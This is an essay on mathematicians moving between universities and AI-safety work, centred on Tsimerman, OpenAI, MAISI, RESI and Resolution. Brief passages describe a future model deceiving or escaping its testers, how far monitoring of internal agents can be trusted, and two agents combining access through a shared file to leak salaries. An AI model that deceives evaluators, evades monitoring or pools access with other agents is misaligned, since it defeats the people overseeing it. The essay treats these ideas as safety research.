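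Litt has changed his mind about AI since 2025, but he is more hopeful about mathematics. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* recounts that he gave the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu three-to-one odds that no AI would be writing number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, by 2030. He conceded less than 18 months later, in August 2026. No such paper had appeared, but he expected one very soon. Even so, he said the models' best work covered "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do", and he thought an amazing period of growth might be starting. In *Daniel Litt*, a September interview for the investment firm a16z, Li and Litt (2026) discussed the models' remaining weaknesses, including building theories and identifying the right questions.

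On 11 September, twenty-five Fields medallists issued a declaration that calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding and describes the goals of AI companies and mathematicians as "severely misaligned" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The signatories include Tao, Peter Scholze, Maryna Viazovska and Yu Deng, who won the medal alongside Tsimerman. They object to companies using major problems as a benchmark to show off their models, but do not dispute that AI can solve such problems. Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* connects the declaration with many mathematicians' growing alarm.

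If Litt and the medallists are right, mathematicians still have a great deal to do, and Tsimerman gives up more by leaving than he thinks. That would weaken his case but not refute it, because he is unusually devoted to the part of mathematics that AI does best. The declaration also gives mathematicians a reason to distrust OpenAI, but it describes harm to mathematics, and Tsimerman fears something much worse.

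### The Leiden Declaration

An earlier declaration deals more directly with jobs in the industry. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) grew out of a workshop in the Netherlands in September 2025. It appeared on 2 June and has about 4,400 signatories. The International Mathematical Union, which awards the Fields Medal, endorsed it the same day, according to the declaration's *News* page.

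The declaration sets out values that its 16 authors want to preserve. Proofs should give certainty and show why a result is true. Named people should take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness, and others should be able to understand the argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should share standards for judging work and decide for themselves which questions matter. The authors think AI threatens all of these values, for example by producing convincing false proofs, using published work without citing it, and drawing researchers towards questions that suit AI tools.

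They ask mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, keep humans responsible for authorship, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary. They want public laboratories for automated mathematics that are administratively and financially independent of industry. They also advise governments not to believe the hype, because companies have a strong commercial reason to exaggerate what their products can do.

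The declaration does not forbid mathematicians from joining OpenAI. It acknowledges that companies offer lucrative jobs, computing power and interesting work while universities are short of money and academic jobs are insecure. But it says employees must be free to speak openly about corporate policies. By that standard, whether Tsimerman's move is acceptable depends largely on what OpenAI lets him say.

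The show notes for the August episode of the podcast Theories of Everything (TOE) list Tsimerman's disagreements with the declaration as a topic, without explaining them. One disagreement is probably about emphasis. The declaration's ethical concerns include warfare, mass surveillance and environmental damage, but not human extinction. It also warns against overestimating AI, while Tsimerman complains that people have not taken his warnings about AI's progress seriously.

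The notes also link to *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, an essay in which Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who attended the workshop, explains why he did not sign the declaration. He agrees with most of the recommendations but doubts that mathematicians should try to preserve the personal ownership of results. If an AI solves a problem and a person then makes the solution understandable to others, he would give most of the credit to that person. He also does not want to defend the present system of peer-reviewed journals. He most fears that people will stop putting in the years it takes to become experts, leaving a vast mathematical literature that nobody understands. Tsimerman may not share these views.

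### Ken Ono's leave from Virginia

Ken Ono, another prominent number theorist, made a similar move before Tsimerman. He took leave from an endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math, a start-up that develops AI for checking proofs. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he dates his change of mind to a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, where mathematicians were compiling 50 hard problems to test AI. One of OpenAI's models could already discuss his specialities at a level that a new graduate student might need a year to reach, and he spent the next two months depressed about his future.

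Ono was more optimistic than Tsimerman. He concluded that AI would take over much of the routine work and leave people more time for creative questions, and he wondered whether helping with this would serve science better than writing 20 more papers for a few specialists. At Axiom he helps make AI better at mathematics by explaining to engineers how mathematicians work. Tsimerman joined a safety team because he thinks the same progress is dangerous.

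The two cases show that a number theorist can leave a university for an AI company without sharing Tsimerman's fears. They also show why financial interests need disclosing. Ono said his salary was similar to his old one, and the article originally reported him as saying that he had no equity in Axiom, which investors valued at $1.6 billion. Two days after publication, an editor's note corrected the article to say that he does have shares. Readers can take the shares into account when they weigh his view of AI, though the shares do not make that view wrong.

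### What universities lose

Huxiu warns that universities could lose many of their best mathematicians while the private labs keep their most important research unpublished. Mathematicians told Coda Story they fear that talented young people will spend their careers refining proprietary algorithms instead of doing research that others can use. The labs' much larger computing budgets also attract mathematicians.

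When Tsimerman helped check the unit distance result in May, he was a university professor judging a company's claim from outside. He would find that much harder now, even if his judgement were just as good, because OpenAI pays him. Each expert who leaves a university also makes the remaining ones busier, and some of them will be hoping for a job at the company whose claims they are checking.

Still, the loss from this one move is small. He had spent most of his career on number theory, so his departure barely reduces the number of people studying AI independently, and he had largely stopped training students before he left. He may return with knowledge that few professors have, although confidentiality could limit what he can teach.

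Enough mathematicians remain outside the AI companies to put some pressure on them. In September, Gowers and others formed an independent group, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, that is advising OpenAI on how to release its mathematical results. The loss would become serious if dozens of others followed Tsimerman and few came back. Public laboratories like those the Leiden Declaration proposes would help, as would university jobs secure enough to compete with industry offers.

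### When motives matter

Tsimerman could want a new challenge and a higher salary and still be right about AI safety. Anyone can examine the taxonomy or a theorem about safe agents without knowing why he wrote it. Most people have several reasons for changing jobs, and he may not know how much each one mattered.

Tsimerman's motives matter when the public has to take his word for something. Suppose he says that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents works well, and nobody outside the company can see the records. People would have to consider how likely he would be to say so if the monitoring were poor.

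To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the public thinks the monitoring is equally likely to be good or bad. An independent examiner would approve a good system 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, so approval raises the chance that the system is good to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. An employee who is reluctant to criticise the company might approve a good system 99% of the time and a bad one 80% of the time, so the employee's approval raises the chance only to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.8), or about 55%.

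Criticism, unlike praise, is stronger evidence when it comes from the employee than from the examiner. The employee would criticise a bad system 20% of the time and a good one only 1% of the time, so criticism raises the chance that the system is bad to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. The examiner's criticism would raise it to about 88%. If Tsimerman criticises OpenAI's safeguards while he works there, people should take it very seriously, but his praise should reassure them only a little.

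This problem applies mainly to his choice of OpenAI, rather than to his belief that AI is dangerous. He published that belief before he announced the move, and others can examine his reasons for it, but outsiders cannot see how much access he has at OpenAI or whether managers listen to him. His account of these matters would be more useful if he disclosed any shares he holds in the company and said what it does not allow him to discuss.

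## The independent institute he co-founded two months later

In the week of 8 September 2026, less than seven weeks after he said he would join OpenAI, Tsimerman announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) and would be its scientific director. The institute is not affiliated with a larger institution or company, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. It will operate from the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety organisations are based, and its first full research semester begins in January 2027. Hemmadi reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members there for a semester and has an initial US$10 million from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Neither article names another co-founder.

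### Whether he works at OpenAI

It is unclear from the published accounts whether Tsimerman ever started at OpenAI or, if he did, whether he still works there. He was still explaining the move in August, first to TOE and then in the interview that mathbabe announced on the 26th. Two weeks later, Hemmadi mentioned a leave to work at OpenAI, which does not show that the work had begun. On 10 September, Be Giant described him as a Toronto professor shifting his focus from his earlier mathematics to MAISI, and did not describe him as an OpenAI employee. When Tsimerman wrote for TIME at the end of November, the magazine's summary introduced him only as a Fields medallist.

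He may hold both positions. MAISI's first full semester doesn't begin until January, so he could have spent the autumn at OpenAI while preparing the institute. This is the simplest explanation, because none of these accounts reports that he left the company or turned the job down, but it is still a guess. Be Giant's description of the institute as unaffiliated is slight evidence against it, because a reporter who knew that the scientific director also worked for OpenAI would have had good reason to mention it.

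The answer affects how far people can rely on MAISI's independence. A director with a salary or shares from OpenAI could still run an honest institute, but readers of its work would want to know. OpenAI has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors. MAISI does not have that role, but a similar public statement about its director would answer the question. If Tsimerman never started at OpenAI, he did not act on his own argument for working in a lab.

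### Three explanations for the institute

Neither September article quotes Tsimerman as taking back what he said in July, though he may no longer think that a lab is the best place for him. He told Be Giant that "we don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are comfortable when nobody knows the answers. If ideas are missing, thirty mathematicians might supply some without seeing an internal model. But he had little time to change his mind. The notice for the interview about OpenAI appeared 13 days before Hemmadi's article about MAISI. Persuading a funder to commit $10 million probably took longer than that, so he was most likely planning the institute while he was still explaining the OpenAI job to interviewers.

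He may instead have meant his claim about labs to apply only to himself, or only to some kinds of work. The words "for him" in Rieger's report support this. A professor with students to supervise and a family in another city may be able to spare a semester but not take a job at OpenAI, and MAISI suits that person well. But Tsimerman is leading the institute himself, which fits this reading less well. He also told Be Giant that he wants to look at the "pile of numbers" inside a neural network and extract what it has learned. That is close to what the Wall Street Journal had reported about his plans for OpenAI, so he does not seem to be dividing the work by subject. He could be dividing it by material, with theory and open-weight models at MAISI and unreleased models at OpenAI. That would be sensible, though he has not described it that way in these interviews.

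The institute could also complement a job at OpenAI. Hemmadi describes MAISI as a way for professors to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. Someone who knows both groups could introduce them, and the Bay Area is the obvious place to do it. However, Be Giant mentions other AI safety organisations as partners, not labs. The plan also doesn't depend on Tsimerman working at OpenAI, since the company's researchers could lecture at MAISI anyway.

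He probably wanted to work in a lab himself and also wanted other mathematicians to be able to enter the field without giving up their posts. If he spends the spring of 2027 working full-time for MAISI and does not return to OpenAI, it will seem much more likely that he changed his mind.

### What thirty professors can do in a semester

MAISI will run seminars, working groups and guest lectures, as a university mathematics department does. Tsimerman wants newcomers to learn existing theories quickly before they try to add to them. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a similar but shorter programme, *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, for just under six weeks at the end of 2025. That is less than half a semester, which is enough time to learn what the open problems are but not to make much progress on them.

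If AI overtakes mathematicians by July 2028, as Tsimerman forecasts, MAISI can hold about three semesters before then, in the spring and autumn of 2027 and the spring of 2028. Those semesters would host at most 90 professors, all starting as beginners. The money may run out sooner. If each visitor costs $150,000 in salary, housing and computing, an invented but plausible figure, a full semester would cost $4.5 million. The initial grant would then cover two semesters, with $1 million left for staff and offices.

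MAISI will skip peer review when necessary and publish in whatever form is quickest, such as lecture notes or blog posts. Mathematics journals can take a year or more to review a paper, and by then a result about current AI systems may be out of date. Computers can now check many proofs much faster, but an experienced referee might still catch a false assumption about a real AI system. If a lab relied on a flawed guarantee from a blog post, the mistake could do harm before anyone noticed. MAISI could reduce this risk by asking two or three outsiders to spend a week looking for errors in each important result.

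Fast publication also gives every developer, including careless ones, the same information. That is good if the result is a method for limiting what agents can do, but less clearly good if it is one of the riskier theories of how training data shapes a model.

"We really aren't interested in credit at all," Tsimerman told Be Giant, adding that MAISI's founders would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem before the institute opened. A Fields medallist can take that attitude with little risk to his career, and so can most tenured professors. A young researcher who spends a semester on unreviewed notes may have nothing to show a hiring committee. Inviting faculty members largely avoids this risk, but it leaves out many of the people with the most time and energy to change fields.

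### RESI and the example of cryptography

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is another independent non-profit, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with the AI researcher Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and helped invent zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement is true without revealing anything else.

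RESI aims to make superintelligence safe by design. Its founders want to specify a safety property in advance, rather than rely on tests, and build a mechanism whose guarantees they can analyse before anyone uses the system. Their model is cryptography, where early designers patched codes only after someone broke them, until researchers found exact definitions of security.

One of those definitions, which Goldwasser and Silvio Micali developed in the 1980s, works like a game. An attacker picks two messages, such as "attack" and "retreat". The defender encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker has to guess which. The encryption is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. This rules out any public-key system that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the attacker could encrypt both messages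 with the public key and see which result matches. The definition therefore shows that a secure system has to add randomness, without anyone having to list all the ways to break a code.

Some AI safety problems might allow a similar definition. Suppose an agent can read a company's payroll and writes public reports. The company could require that nobody reading the reports can tell which of two possible payrolls the agent saw. That would be an exact standard for leaks, and a mechanism might meet it. Meeting that standard would not stop the agent from writing a false report. A cryptographic guarantee also rests on an assumption, usually that some calculation would take too long, and an AI system that found a faster method could defeat it.

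RESI also plans to study whether guarantees still hold when people combine systems. For example, one agent might be able to read a company's payroll but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can send emails but not read the payroll. Each is safe on its own, but if the first can write to a file that the second reads, the salaries can get out. It would be useful to prove that this cannot happen in a company with hundreds of agents, and cryptographers have long experience with this sort of problem.

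The institute hopes to start with AI agents helping at every stage of its research, from proposing ideas to checking proofs. It relies on its researchers, visitors and speakers for links with the labs. They bring knowledge of the labs' problems, but a visitor cannot bring an unreleased model or confidential training records. RESI does intend to test promising designs in real systems. It had not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups when it set out its plans, so it is too early to judge its results.

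RESI's founders expect companies to adopt designs that give more assurance without making a product less useful, because safety concerns already delay some releases. That expectation fits OpenAI's record, but companies probably wouldn't adopt a safer design that is slower or more expensive without regulation, which RESI also wants to influence.

### Irving's organisation, Resolution

Resolution, which turned Hironaka's theorem into computer-checked code, is the larger and more advanced venture. Geoffrey Irving, its co-founder and chief scientist, came from the UK's AI Security Institute, as he told 80,000 Hours. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from that institute's alignment team and the non-profit Timaeus launched it in June as Sequent. Two weeks later, Irving wrote, they found that a friend had just started a formal verification company with the same name, so they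 renamed theirs.

The founders' reason for starting the institute challenges the case for working in a lab. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue that the labs' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence, before training a superintelligence, that things will go well. A lab usually trains a model, tests it and corrects the faults it finds, which works if the model is harmless enough to test. If the first superintelligent model could deceive its testers or escape from them, the lab would need good reasons to trust it before training it.

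Reed, who interviewed Irving in late June, summarises him as expecting a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. If Irving is right, evidence from today's internal models may not apply to the models that matter most, which makes access to today's models less valuable. Access is still useful, because theorists have to choose assumptions about how AI systems learn, and experiments on the newest models are the best available way to check them.

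Irving and his colleagues are pursuing several approaches at once and accept that all of them could fail. If ten independent approaches each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they all depended on the same mistaken assumption, they would fail together, and the chance would be much closer to 10%. Trying several approaches therefore helps most when they differ in their assumptions as well as their methods.

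Resolution's $160 million grant, also from Coefficient Giving, is 16 times MAISI's initial funding. NeuronFeed, an AI news site, reports that Resolution pays more than universities and other non-profits usually do, but less than the labs when the labs' shares are included. Resolution needs computing power for AI-assisted reasoning and experiments. It does not plan to train large models, so it would need a lab's help to test its theories on a frontier model.

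MAISI has already used its agents to formalise Hironaka's theorem. The agents read about 100 billion tokens, mostly text they had already processed, and wrote about 300 million, according to Clark. The code cost less than 25 cents a line, and MAISI's whole grant would pay for about 74 such projects if it spent the money on nothing else.

Irving and Kalai both used to work at OpenAI and now do theoretical safety work outside it, which complicates Tsimerman's argument. They may have been able to leave because they had already learned how a lab works, in which case Tsimerman could reasonably start by working at one. But Daniel Murfet came to Resolution through Timaeus, so a job at a frontier lab is not the only preparation.

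### Why these institutes are not part of universities

Tsimerman could have looked for mathematicians interested in safety without leaving Toronto. The Fields Institute's *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI* describes a centre there, led by the mathematician Kasra Rafi, that brings mathematicians together with computer scientists and machine learning researchers. The centre studies both how mathematics can make AI safer and more transparent and how AI can help mathematicians make discoveries, whereas an institute devoted only to safety can spend all its time on the first.

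Researchers don't need a separate institute to get funding either. The University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025) reports $412,500 over two years from the same funder that supports MAISI, for work to make AI agents safer and more reliable. MAISI's initial grant is about 24 times as large. The advantage of an independent institute is that thirty people can set aside their teaching and committees at the same time and work on related problems in the same building. Unlike a new institute, a university can offer a permanent job to someone whose research takes ten years or whose findings annoy a funder.

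MAISI could help the universities by sending its visitors back to them. A professor who has spent a semester learning how neural networks work can teach students about them and check a lab's mathematical claims without being on its payroll. If thirty people returned to thirty departments, they would add more independent scrutiny than Tsimerman's move removes.

### Pressure from donors and labs

MAISI and Resolution both depend heavily on Coefficient Giving, so a change in its priorities could damage both at once. Coefficient Giving has made more than $4 billion in grants since 2014 for causes that include global health, biosecurity and AI safety. It has links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in that movement worry about human extinction, so an institute that wants a second grant has a reason to prefer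 questions about superintelligence to questions about, say, biased hiring software.

Tsimerman would probably have chosen superintelligence anyway. He told Be Giant that he worries about "all of" the concerns people raise about AI, including its effects on society and the economy, but that his priority is the science of superintelligence. He had co-written the taxonomy of omnicidal futures the year before MAISI received its money. A funder can still shape a field without changing anyone's mind, by giving more resources to people who already agree with it.

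The funder also has a personal connection to Anthropic, because its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president. This is a reason for MAISI and Resolution to look for other donors, though it does not show that Anthropic has any say over either. Resolution plans to look for them once it can demonstrate progress, which puts pressure on it to favor work that is easy to demonstrate. A donor can see 600,000 lines of checked code. A proof that a popular approach to safety can never work might be more valuable, but it looks like a failure to anyone who was paying for that approach. RESI sensibly lists such impossibility results among its goals.

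Labs can put pressure on an institute without giving it any money. MAISI's visitors can learn from OpenAI's engineers only if OpenAI lets those engineers come and talk. If a visitor published a blog post arguing that the company's monitoring rests on a false assumption, OpenAI could stop sending speakers, and the next thirty professors would learn less. The institute's leaders might soften such a post to avoid this, even if nobody at OpenAI asked them to. METR has a similar problem when it investigates labs, but MAISI is in a stronger position because much of its work needs only published theory and open-weight models, so it could still hold its seminars if it lost every contact at OpenAI.

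Recruitment may be the greater risk. MAISI will bring mathematicians to the Bay Area, teach them about neural networks and introduce them to people whose employers pay several times a professor's salary. If ten of the first thirty took jobs at labs, the institute would have trained staff for those companies. Some of the ten might do excellent safety work, but donors who paid for independent expertise would have a fair complaint. MAISI could answer it only by tracking where its visitors go and publishing the numbers.
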